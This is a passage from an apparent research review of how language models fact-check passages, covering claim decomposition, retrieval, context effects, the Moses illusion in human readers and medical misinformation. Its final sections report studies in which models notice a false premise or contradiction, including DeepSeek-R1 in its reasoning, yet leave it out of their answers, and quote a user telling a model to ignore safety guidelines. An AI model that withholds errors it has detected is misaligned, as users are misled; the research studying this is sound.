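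Other errors look more random and independent of one another. Pavlíček and colleagues sent a model the same 293 requests twice, with settings meant to make its replies repeatable. The model changed its verdict on 20 of them, and 11 of those changes were from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Each additional claim gives a checker that varies like this another chance to make an error.

*MiniCheck* reports that splitting claims into separate facts made almost no difference for GPT-4, which allows a rough test of whether errors compound. A claim passed only if all of its two to four facts did. With three facts and an error rate of 6.7% for each, balanced accuracy should have fallen from 93% to 88%. Either GPT-4's errors clustered or the separate facts were easier to judge than the original claims. The same small loss per fact would also add up to more over eight or 35 facts than over two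 to four.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* compared two models for labelling the parts of complicated Twitter rumours. One was the language model Qwen3-14B, and the other was a graph neural network, a smaller model trained on links between tweets and news articles. Qwen3-14B then judged each whole rumour from the labelled parts and their matched evidence. Qwen labelled the parts much better, with a macro-F1 of 56.9% against the network's 45.8%. But the scores on whole rumours were close, at 59.6% with Qwen's labels and 58.4% with the network's, though the network's results varied widely between runs.

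The network labelled 35% of the parts "unverified", compared with Qwen's 16%. An "unverified" label lets the final judge decide from the evidence, while a wrong label misleads it. However, abstaining more often led the network to miss almost all the false parts.

The fine-tuned system handles abstentions differently. It compares each claim with up to 30 retrieved passages, starting with the most relevant, and stops at the first one that supports or contradicts the claim. If it finds no such passage, it counts the claim as true. A failed search can therefore make the system miss a false claim but can't cause a false alarm. By contrast, the checker in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) clears an answer only if the evidence supports every claim.

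The default for unresolved claims can change the result substantially. Suppose the search finds nothing for 5% of claims and the error rate on the rest is still 6.7%. On eight-claim passages, counting the unresolved claims as true gives a balanced accuracy of 76%, while counting them as false gives 68%. Counting them as false adds a false alarm each time the search fails on a true claim, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of claims in a passage.

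### Finding the evidence

To check passages, the fine-tuned system had to search for evidence among 2.5 million Wikipedia passages, which included the original of every test passage. Its retriever ranked the right passage in its top 30 results 52% of the time before training on LLM-Oasis and 95% of the time afterward. A checker would usually find it harder to retrieve the right evidence from the open web.

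Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when the search was harder, keeping the claims, the model and the amount of evidence it could read the same. The easy searches described earlier used small stores of evidence that annotators had selected, with about 50 passages for each of the study's two Wikipedia collections. The researchers then switched to all of Wikipedia, some 20.8 million passages, and made a similar change for a third collection, of real-world claims. With a single search per claim, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the collection. The drop for the real-world claims is harder to interpret because web pages also replaced the annotators' summaries.

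On the Wikipedia claims, the loss was among those whose correct label was "not enough information". For 39 of these 65 claims, the small stores had contained nothing on the subject, so the model had little to mislead it. All of Wikipedia contains plenty of related text that doesn't settle the claim, and the model may have read too much into it. A larger collection can therefore cause errors even when the search has no decisive evidence to miss.

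Retrieval raised GPT-4o's score on LLM-Oasis by about seven points. It did little or nothing for the open-weights models, whose scores changed by between −4.3 and +1.9 points. The search usually returned the right passage, so Scirè and colleagues conclude that these models mostly failed to use it.

### Length and position of the evidence

One possible reason is the amount of text. A model read about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per item in the claim test and about 4,000 in the passage test with retrieval. To test whether length mattered, Scirè and colleagues cut the input off at lengths from 2,000 to 18,000 tokens. Most models' scores stayed about the same, and two rose moderately with more text.

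That result is weaker evidence than it seems. A shorter input contains less distracting text but may also omit evidence the model needs, and the two effects could cancel out. The inputs averaged 4,000 tokens, so most probably fitted within the longer limits, and raising the cut-off from 16,000 to 18,000 would have changed very few.

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) kept the evidence the same and varied only the text around it. They gave five Llama and Qwen models single claims from three collections, with the correct evidence placed within filler from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The total length ranged from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and the evidence appeared at 11 positions from beginning to end.

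Accuracy generally fell as the input grew longer, and it was usually lowest when the evidence was somewhere in the middle. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the LLM-Oasis tests, was badly affected. On claims from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that adds evidence from tables, it scored 62% with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. It scored between 69% and 75% when the evidence was at the beginning of a longer input. Its score fell to 52%, lower than with no evidence, when the evidence was halfway through 16,000 tokens.

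Larger models performed better. Qwen3-32B scored between 76% and 83% on the same claims when the evidence was halfway through the text, and its worst result came at 4,000 tokens rather than 16,000. So length can seriously reduce accuracy, but the effect depends on the model, and longer text isn't always worse.

These results don't apply directly to the passage test. Filler about llamas is irrelevant to nearly every claim, whereas a search about the Amazon returns other passages about the Amazon, some of which may seem to support the wrong country. Scirè and colleagues' retriever also ranked results by relevance, while Bernardelle and colleagues deliberately put the evidence where it was hard to use.

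### Newer models on similar tests

Scirè and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and later models have done better on many other tasks. Two studies from 2026 suggest that finding an error in a longer text remained difficult, although models in both studies had to locate the error, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from LLM-Oasis.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) altered words and numbers in Japanese newspaper articles to imitate mistakes the newspaper had previously corrected. They used 1,200 articles, left 100 of them unaltered, and changed every occurrence of an altered word so that the article stayed consistent. Without search, GPT-5.4 found 39% of the altered words, and when it marked a word, it was right 79% of the time. Like GPT-4o on LLM-Oasis, it was more likely to miss errors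 than to raise false alarms.

GPT-5.4 did best on errors that contradicted the rest of the article. It did much worse on errors that took outside knowledge to detect, which were the majority. In the Amazon passage, placing most of the forest in Peru would be one of these harder errors, since nothing else in the passage gives Brazil's share. A search might therefore have helped GPT-5.4 considerably. It did worse still on 147 real mistakes from published corrections, perhaps partly because detecting some of them required facts that only the reporter or the people in the story knew.

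In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of a set of academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 3 of 6 errors when given one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in two small batches, and 4 of 144 in six larger batches. In the larger batches it also reported errors that didn't exist, including a "quantum-powered toaster".

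Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the scale of the task, but note that the model had to fetch the papers from web addresses. That caveat deserves more weight than the scale of the task. The larger batches each contained eight papers, yet the model found 15 of the 21 errors in a small batch of seven. One extra paper is unlikely to account for such a difference, and the model may have failed to open the files. The results for smaller batches are more informative, though they rest on only 36 errors. Gemini found 9 of 12 absurd insertions, such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain", but only 6 of 12 statements whose meaning had been reversed.

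Parekh and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues, in which the best model found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had inserted into long technical documents. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, so these figures may understate what current systems can do.

### Separating the causes

The two LLM-Oasis tests differ in at least four ways, so the gap between 93.3% and 69.2%, or between 89.5% and 68.0%, can't be attributed to any one of them. An experiment could change the differences one at a time.

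| Possible cause | Claim test | Passage test | Experiment to isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | One | About eight | Give the checker all the claims in a passage separately, each with the right evidence, and combine the verdicts |
| Retrieval | Right evidence supplied | Search of 2.5 million passages | Keep the passages the same, and compare supplied evidence with search results of equal length |
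| Length of evidence | About 100 tokens in all | About 4,000 tokens in all | Always include the right evidence, and vary the amount and position of other text |
| Surrounding text | None | About seven true claims | Ask about the same marked claim alone and inside its passage, with the same evidence |

The experiment on number would also measure how errors add up across a passage, instead of assuming that they are independent. If the checker cleared far more than 57% of the true passages, its errors would have to be clustered or less common on the claims that the original test left out. Repeating the experiment with two, four and eight claims from the same passages would show how fast false alarms accumulate.

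The retrieval experiment should use the original Wikipedia text as evidence rather than GPT-4's paraphrase. The false passage is nearly a copy of the paraphrase, so a model that had both could find the error by comparing them. Even the original would make the task easier than it is in practice, where no single source is likely to cover the same facts in the same order.

The effect of surrounding text needs the most careful comparison, because adding sentences also makes the input longer. One could place the Peru claim among true statements about the Amazon in one condition, and among true statements of the same total length about an unrelated subject in the other. The model would give one verdict in each condition, on the marked claim. A lower score with the Amazon statements would suggest that their connection to the claim, rather than their length, made it harder to judge.

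GPT-4o receives all the claims together, unlike the last stage of the fine-tuned system, and it tends to accept false passages. It may lack the relevant information, or it may process the passage without checking each claim. The accurate statements may also make the false one more believable.

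## Coherence, credibility and truth

The third premise is that the surrounding text doesn't affect how a checker judges a statement. But someone who has just read several accurate facts about the Amazon rainforest may accept the next claim more readily, either because the passage fits together well or because its writer seems to know the subject.

Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together, and a coherent text need not be true. In a good detective novel, the train times match the alibis and every clue has an explanation, although none of it happened. A text can also be accurate without being coherent, as in "The Pacific is the largest ocean. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes. Moscow is the capital of Russia." Credibility is how trustworthy a text or its source appears, and a credible text can still be wrong. A hospital discharge note looks just as authoritative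 when one line gives the patient bad advice.

Incoherence can expose a falsehood, but coherence can't establish a truth. The Peru passage, for instance, is consistent from beginning to end.

### When true neighbours are evidence

Trusting a detail because of the statements around it isn't always a mistake. Suppose a reader knows only that an author is equally likely to be careful, getting 99% of statements right, or careless, getting 70% right. Before any checking, the chance that a given statement is true is the average of the two, about 85%. The reader then looks up seven of the author's eight statements and finds them all true. A careful author would manage this 93% of the time (0.99⁷) and a careless one only 8% of the time (0.7⁷), so the author is now 92% likely to be careful. The chance that the eighth statement is true has risen to

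0.92 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.70 ≈ 97%.

The seven statements may have nothing to do with the subject of the eighth. They are evidence about the author.

Now suppose a tester takes accurate passages of eight statements and plants exactly one error, in a random position, in half of them. Any given statement has a 1 in 16 chance of being false, or about 6%. The reader again finds seven statements true. If the tester left the passage alone, this was bound to happen. If the tester altered it, this happens only when the error is in the eighth statement, which is one time in eight. The chance that the eighth statement is false is therefore

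(½ × ⅛) ÷ (½ × ⅛ + ½) = 1/9 ≈ 11%.

Each statement that turns out to be true leaves fewer places for the error, so the remaining statements become more suspect even as the passage as a whole looks more credible.

| Statements found true | Unknown author: chance the next is false | Planted error: chance the next is false | Planted error: chance the passage contains an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5% | 6.3% | 50% |
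| 4 | 6.8% | 8.3% | 33% |
| 7 | 3.4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

This difference can change the reader's conclusion even when the other seven statements and the result of the check are the same. Suppose the reader also checks the eighth statement, using a method that is right 93.3% of the time on true and false statements alike, and the result is "false". With the unknown author, the statement has only a 33% chance of being false, so the reader should overrule the check. In the planted-error test, the chance is 64%, so the reader should flag the statement.

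LLM-Oasis closely resembles the planted-error test, since half its passages contain one falsified claim among about eight. But language models learn largely from texts whose authors were trying to be accurate, so they may treat a test passage as if it came from a fairly trustworthy author. This would help explain why most models accepted so many falsified passages as true, but it is a conjecture, and a lack of knowledge could produce the same bias.

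Trusting a statement because the ones around it are true is sound if the reader has verified those others, and if whatever causes the errors would probably have affected some of them too. General carelessness probably would, but a typing error, a deliberate insertion or a sentence added later by someone else probably would not. Even an honest author may be reliable about geography and unreliable about statistics, in which case seven correct place names are weak evidence that a percentage is correct.

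### Agreement within one text

The statements in a passage often seem to support one another, but this is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. Suppose two witnesses independently answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 90% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the witnesses agree, the chance that they are right is 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, the chance is still 90%.

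An author's sentences are usually closer to repetition than to independent evidence. Someone who wrongly believes that most of the Amazon rainforest lies in Peru may add that Peru's government controls most of it, and that a logging ban in Peru would protect more trees than one in Brazil. The three sentences agree because they come from the same mistake. A checker that counts them as three pieces of evidence will become more confident with every sentence the author adds.

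Separate texts can also agree with one another and still be false. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (Malkoç, 2026) describes a "synthetic chorus effect", in which one person uses generative AI to surround a false health claim with cloned websites, invented patient testimonials and fake social-media profiles. Malkoç proposes the effect as a hypothesis to be tested, but however common it is, ten search results that agree are little better evidence than one if they share an origin.

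### Errors that readers miss

Psychologists have studied unnoticed errors for decades, often by asking "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the original experiments on this "Moses illusion", which Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. Participants answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, even though they had the relevant knowledge and knew that some questions might be faulty.

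Erickson and Mattson then turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether they were true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%. Judging the statement resembles checking a single claim, while the question presupposes the falsehood and directs attention to the number of animals. But the rewording also moved Moses to the beginning of the sentence, which may explain part of the improvement.

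Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with about 900 people. Each participant answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and could mark any question as unanswerable. In one experiment, 200 people recruited online were fooled by 53% of the faulty questions and correctly rejected about a third, while wrongly rejecting only about 2% of the sound ones. The researchers later asked about each fact directly, and excluding the facts people didn't know lowered the error rate by just two points. Money also made little difference in another experiment, where students who could win or lose 30 cents per question were fooled by an average of 8.1 of the 20 faulty questions, compared with 9.6 for students with nothing at stake.

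One explanation is that people compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it once enough of it matches. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, point out that Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God connected with water. Replacing Moses with Nixon makes the illusion disappear. The Peru claim has the same structure as the Moses question, because Peru is a South American country that contains part of the rainforest. Few readers would accept Portugal in its place. If this explanation is right, true details can hide a false one by completing the match, without making the author seem any more trustworthy.

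Longer texts can also lead people to adopt errors about things they know. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues tested people's general knowledge. Two weeks later, the participants read stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb, and then took another knowledge test. Summarizing this experiment in *More than true or false*, Abendroth and Richter (2026) report that people accepted errors from the stories even when they had answered correctly on the first test.

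Obvious remedies haven't worked well. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), neither warning students about errors nor giving them simpler stories made them rely less on the false details. *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge* reports that extra reading time made readers rely on them more. In both studies, having readers judge the text for errors as they read reduced this reliance but didn't eliminate it. In sentence-by-sentence tasks of this kind, people catch about 30% of the errors, although they know enough to catch at least 70%.

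The later knowledge tests are only indirect evidence of whether readers noticed an error, because a reader could notice one in a story and still repeat it afterwards. Readers of fiction also have good reason not to question every fact. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* reports that people were better protected if they had recently studied the correct answers, but not if they had recalled them from memory. This may matter for the design of checkers, because the language models given no evidence in the LLM-Oasis tests were also relying on memory.

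In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) directly measured how well readers detect contradictions that take no outside knowledge to spot. Their 180 participants read 20 short stories one sentence at a time and judged whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. In one story, Henry and Arthur watch some men playing cards in a park, and several sentences later Arthur wants to go back to the chess game. Participants flagged only 57% of these contradictory sentences. They also flagged about 4% of the same sentences when the earlier text was consistent with them, such as when the men had been playing chess, so their balanced accuracy was about 76%.

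Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason participants missed contradictions. They had seen an example with the contradiction marked and explained, and the researchers had excluded 37 people who failed attention checks. Forgetting doesn't seem to account for all the misses either. At the end, participants had to say which game the men had been playing. For stories with a contradiction, they chose the earlier version, or both versions, about 80% of the time. So some of them probably remembered the card game and accepted the chess game anyway, although guesses could account for part of the difference.

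Frick and Schüler took their method from a 2023 study by Singer and colleagues, in which readers missed nearly half of the contradictions. In a separate experiment, readers of the same texts had slowed down at the contradictory sentences. A contradiction can thus slow readers who don't notice it, just as a language model can detect an error without reporting it.

Checking a claim on its own removes the influence of the surrounding text, but readers' existing beliefs can still bias their judgment. Abendroth and Richter gave participants 56 separate claims about 14 scientific controversies, such as the use of biofuels, and found that they made more mistakes on false claims that fitted what they already believed.

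### Does easy reading hide errors?

Language models write smoothly, and smooth writing might make errors harder to notice. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take in information. Statements that are easy to process tend to seem familiar, and familiar statements tend to seem true. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* found that this can happen even when people already know the correct information.

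Song and Schwarz tested whether making a text harder to read would help people notice a false detail. They gave 32 students the Moses question and an ordinary question about Switzerland, printed in either a clear font or a hard-to-read one. In the clear font, 88% fell for the Moses question, compared with 53% in the hard-to-read font. A second experiment, with 60 students, asked what had swallowed Joshua (it was Jonah who was swallowed). The table shows the share of correct responses. For the Moses and Joshua questions, the correct response was to say that the question had no answer.

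| Question | Clear font | Difficult font |
|---|---|---|
| Moses | 6% | 40% |
| Switzerland, same students | 88% | 53% |
| Average | 47% | 47% |
| Joshua | 23% | 40% |
| Switzerland, same students | 63% | 50% |
| Average | 43% | 45% |

The difficult font seems to have made students doubt their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. That helped with the faulty question but hurt with the ordinary one, so the average barely changed. With so few students and only two questions each, a modest overall benefit is still possible.

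Larger studies of reasoning problems give little reason to expect a benefit from hard-to-read fonts. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) combined a well-known experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the font had no effect on how many problems people solved. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a database of replications, records another failed replication. The original study reported a fairly large benefit (0.64 standard deviations), while the repeat found −0.03. Neither result concerns the Moses question, but both cast doubt on the idea that difficult fonts make people think more carefully.

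Easy reading may even help people detect false information. In *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, Fort and Shulman (2024) gave 1,019 people an easy or difficult task before asking them to tell true information from false. For example, some had to name two leaders of technology companies and others eight. People given the easier task reported that it took less effort. Those who reported less effort tended to be more confident in their understanding of current events, and more confident people tended to be better at detecting false information. However, the study controlled only the difficulty of the task, so people may have been more confident because they were already good at spotting misinformation. The task also came before the false statements, so the study provides little evidence about finding an error inside a smoothly written paragraph.

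The evidence is stronger for partial matching than for fluency. Comparing each detail with its source probably helps a checker more than reading a rougher version of the passage.

### False advice in hospital notes

Credibility may also influence language models. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, that used false medical claims from three sources. Doctors added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The other sources were health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. In the basic prompt, the researchers asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information.

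The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* describes a study of 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that they accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from social media.

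Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, told Mount Sinai that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between hospital notes and Reddit can't establish that, because the false claims were different, although Dennstädt describes them as "the same or similar". Doctors invented the claims in the notes, while the Reddit myths, such as a recommendation to put garlic in the rectum, were already in circulation. A model's training data may contain many refutations of such myths, but it is unlikely to contain a refutation of an invented recommendation about cold milk. The notes also contained real clinical information that the Reddit posts lacked.

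Researchers could isolate the effect of format by putting every false claim into both formats, so that the cold-milk advice also appeared in a Reddit post and the garlic advice in a discharge note. A third version would present each claim alone. All three versions would also need true recommendations, because a model can have a low acceptance rate if it is too suspicious or refuses to answer. Dennstädt notes that one medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the false claims because it refused to answer almost anything.

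Another part of the study comes closer to isolating credibility, because Omar and colleagues presented the same claims with different endorsements. Adding that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the statement made the models accept more false claims overall, while adding that many people supported it reduced acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. So an endorsement can change a model's verdict on the same claim in either direction. The models may have learned that people often appeal to popularity when they lack better evidence.

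The averages also combine models with very different results. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4b-it accepted over 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Models newer than GPT-4o may well do better.

Warnings may help models more than they helped readers of stories. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a related study in which Omar and colleagues put one made-up disease, symptom or test into each of several fictional patient cases. The models often explained the invented term as if it were real, but adding a one-line warning to the prompt greatly reduced these errors.

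### Unrelated text before a claim

A text can affect a verdict without being authoritative or even relevant. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked five open-weights models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy and a true counterpart of each. Each model judged every claim both alone and after a short, unrelated passage about everyday activities. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to "accept".

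All five models were more likely to accept false claims after the unrelated passages. The average increase across models ranged from about 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the claim. Acceptance of false claims rose by 14.22 points more than acceptance of true ones, so balanced accuracy fell by about seven points.

The models may not have become worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones. They already accepted true statements about 89% of the time, so there was little room for an increase. If the added text doubled the odds of accepting any claim, a claim with a 50% chance of acceptance would rise to 67%, but one with an 89% chance would rise only to 94%. A general shift towards "accept" could therefore account for much of the difference. But even a general shift contradicts the third premise for these models, because the claims were identical and the added text gave no reason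 to change the verdict.

The experiment can't show whether coherence makes a falsehood more believable, because the added passages were unrelated to the claims. It also compared a passage with no passage, so the result may have come from the mere presence of extra text.

In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, the same five models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and the prompt contained everything they needed to answer correctly. Reviews of irrelevant features, such as packaging, more than doubled the average probability of choosing the wrong product. Praising the wrong product raised its probability by about 19 points and criticising it raised it by 17, so mentioning the product mattered much more than whether the review was positive or negative.

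The researchers tested three commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7, only on workplace decisions with no single correct answer. Accounts of earlier failures or successes changed these models' choices by up to 50 points. This shows that the models are sensitive to context, but not that they would accept more false claims. Qwen3-32B was the only model the researchers tested with reasoning before answering on these decisions, and reasoning did not protect it from the effect. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described the added account as weak evidence and then used it to justify the choice anyway.

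Zheng and colleagues suggest collecting information in one step and making the final decision in another, where the model is given only the relevant facts and their sources. They haven't tested this, and they warn that the selection step could omit or distort something important. A pipeline that extracts claims and judges them one at a time already works in much the same way and carries the same risk.

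## Recognising a falsehood and reporting it

A checker can also detect a falsehood and leave it out of its answer, contrary to the fourth premise. Suppose someone gives a language model the Amazon passage and asks for a one-sentence summary, and the model replies that the rainforest extends into nine countries and lies mostly in Peru. There are several possible reasons:

- The model lacks the knowledge. Nothing in its training told it which country has the largest share.
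- It has the knowledge but doesn't apply it. It would answer "Brazil" to a direct question, but it never compares that fact with the passage.
- It registers the error but says nothing, perhaps because the user only wanted a summary.

In a longer reply, the model might also mention the error too weakly for a reader to notice, for example by remarking near the end that estimates of each country's share vary.

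Asking the model directly about the forest would reveal a lack of knowledge. But if the model answers correctly and still puts Peru in the summary, the answer doesn't show whether it failed to apply what it knew or noticed the error and didn't report it.

### Three hundred false premises

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, measured how often models stop correcting a falsehood when a user adds ordinary task instructions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 short requests, each containing a false assumption, and reviewed every one by hand. One was for a summary of Einstein's speech accepting the Nobel Prize for relativity, although he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect.

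Eight models received each request alone and in up to ten longer versions. The longer versions combined some background (the user is writing a thesis), a format (LaTeX, about 50 words) and a phrase discouraging extra comment, such as "no disclaimers needed". In one example, a user asked about the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008. Given only that request, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. When the user also mentioned a literature review and asked for formal prose limited to what they had outlined, the model described the 2008 launch as fact.

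A language model that was given the falsehood in each request classified the replies. It agreed with human annotators on 93.5% of 200 replies about whether the reply corrected the error.

| Model | Corrected, alone | Corrected, in task requests | Fully accepted, alone | Fully accepted, single task request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 3.3% | 60.0% |
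| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 1.3% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 0.7% | 4.3% |

The scoring behind the "corrected, in task requests" figures is much stricter than it looks. According to the appendix, Chen and colleagues counted a premise as suppressed if the model fully accepted it in any version they tried, so a model that corrected a premise nine times and accepted it once would get no credit for it. GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the 300 premises when they were presented alone, but accepted 259 of those at least once in task requests, which leaves 30, or 10.0% of the 300.

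The last two columns come from a separate test and show how often models accepted the premises under each condition. The bottom row's model is labelled only "Qwen3.5" in that test, presumably meaning the Plus version. GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the premises in a task request and accepted another 5.3% with some hedging. In the remaining 65% or so, it objected to the falsehood, quietly corrected it or left it out.

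Errors accumulate over ten versions of a request much as they do over the claims in a passage. If a model has a 30% chance of accepting a premise each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of accepting it at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. With a 4% chance each time, the result is 34%, close to the 31% that Chen and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting even one acceptance in ten attempts as a failure also changes the ranking, making GPT-5.1 look like the worst of the eight models, although it did better than DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok on single requests.

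The single-request figures are the appropriate measure of how often a model lets a falsehood through. They still show a large effect, with full acceptance rising by an average of 32.6 percentage points across the six models.

### What the users had asked for

Much of that effect depends on the instructions in the requests. Background alone raised full acceptance by an average of 0.4 points, while a length limit raised it by 8.9 and a mild phrase discouraging extra comment raised it by 10.1.

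Chen and colleagues also varied how strongly the request discouraged comment. With only a 50-word limit, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 10.3% of the premises. This rose to 18.3% when the user wanted no extra explanations, 61.0% when the user saw no need to verify the basics, and 90.0% when the user told it to state the claim as fact without caveats. In the last case, the model was following an explicit instruction, though the user presumably didn't want a false date in a thesis. The 90.0% rate is therefore little evidence of how the model responds when it is free to object.

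When the user also told GPT-5.1 to ignore safety guidelines and not to question the premise, acceptance fell to 38.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this wording triggered the model's trained tendency to refuse. Lack of space also can't fully explain why models don't report a falsehood. Gemini accepted 39.5% of the premises with a limit of 3,000 words, but only 14.7% with no limit.

Models also leave errors unreported when nobody has discouraged them from commenting. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) put errors and contradictions into 1,200 maths problems and gave them to 15 models, with and without an instruction to check for errors. The instruction raised the share of flaws that GPT-4o pointed out from 11.0% to 57.4%, and the share that OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out from 4.0% to 74.2%. The best model without the instruction, DeepSeek-V3, pointed out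 40.5%. All these models are now old, and spotting a contradiction in a maths problem requires no outside knowledge, unlike checking the Peru claim.

An instruction to check facts may be less effective when it conflicts with the rest of the request. Chen and colleagues took 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted in context. They then added a fact-checking instruction to the system message, which sets a model's general behaviour, and the model corrected only 20.5% of the premises.

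### Does the model know?

Chen and colleagues argue that the model detects the error but does not act on it. They base this on comparing how Qwen3.5-9B internally processes the same 134 premises in the two conditions.

Hidden states are the lists of numbers that represent each word as it passes through the model's layers. At the words of the false claim, they were almost identical in the two conditions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means that they point in exactly the same direction). The surprisal of those words, which is higher when the model assigns them a lower probability, was also closely correlated between conditions, at 0.96.

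Attention, which measures how much the model draws on each part of the text, did change. Just before the model began its answer, its early layers gave the false claim only about 0.6 times as much attention in the task requests as in the bare ones, while later layers gave it 2 to 2.3 times as much. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model becomes committed to complying in its middle layers, before its attention returns to the error.

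The near-identical hidden states are weak evidence that the model recognised the error, because the same words should produce similar hidden states whether or not the model recognises them as false. Qwen3.5-9B also processes text from left to right, and in the Tesla example the instructions about format and scope come after the false claim, so they couldn't have affected how the model processed that claim.

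Claims that were surprising to the model on their own also tended to be surprising in context. This correlation doesn't show that the claims were surprising because they were false, since Chen and colleagues didn't test true versions of them. "2012" might have been just as surprising to the model as "2008".

The attention results have a different problem, which is that every request the model corrected was short and every one it accepted included task instructions. The change in attention could reflect the form of the request rather than the decision to comply. Comparing task requests that the model corrected with ones it accepted would separate these two explanations.

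A further experiment provides better evidence that the knowledge was available. Chen and colleagues used 30 other premises to calculate the average difference between the model's hidden states in the two conditions, then added that difference to its hidden states as it answered the task requests. This raised the correction rate for the 134 premises from zero to 58.2%, including replies that only expressed doubt. In a test with 20 premises, a random change of the same size produced a rate of 10%. The model could therefore retrieve many of the facts in context, though the added difference may have prompted it to look for an error rather than to report one it had already found. Adding the difference also lowered the model's score on a set of exam questions from 77.6% to 61.0%.

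Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, looked for the correct answer inside Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model. They presented falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways. When they built the falsehood into a question about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France", the model answered as if the falsehood were true for 18 of the 25 facts. When they stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, it gave one to four wrong answers, depending on the wording.

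In 25 of the 29 errors, the correct word ranked among the ten most likely words at some point in the model's later layers. Removing the part of the hidden state associated with the false word restored the right answer in 11 of the 25 cases, while removing a random part restored none. But a correct word such as "Paris" might rank highly because the model associates it with "capital of France", without detecting any conflict.

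Davide and Collovà also trained a simple classifier to tell true premises from false ones using the hidden states, and it was right 77% of the time. Removing the signal the classifier relied on didn't restore any of the 25 answers. So even if researchers can tell from a model's hidden states whether a claim is true, the model may not use that information to answer.

The clearest cases of an unreported error come from models that write out their reasoning. One of Li and colleagues' problems gives two conflicting amounts for the yarn Mariah used, a quarter of a 364-yard skein (91 yards) and 182 yards. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 noted the contradiction and decided to ignore the fraction. Its final answer was based on 182 yards and didn't mention the contradiction. Li and colleagues describe similar behaviour in other reasoning models but don't report how common it is.

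Other models have trouble reporting a false assumption even when asked directly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 500 ordinary questions and 500 that contained a false assumption. When asked whether the questions were sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave the ordinary ones an average score of 0.93 and the faulty ones 0.84. Classifiers using the models' hidden states separated the two kinds of question better than the models' own answers did.

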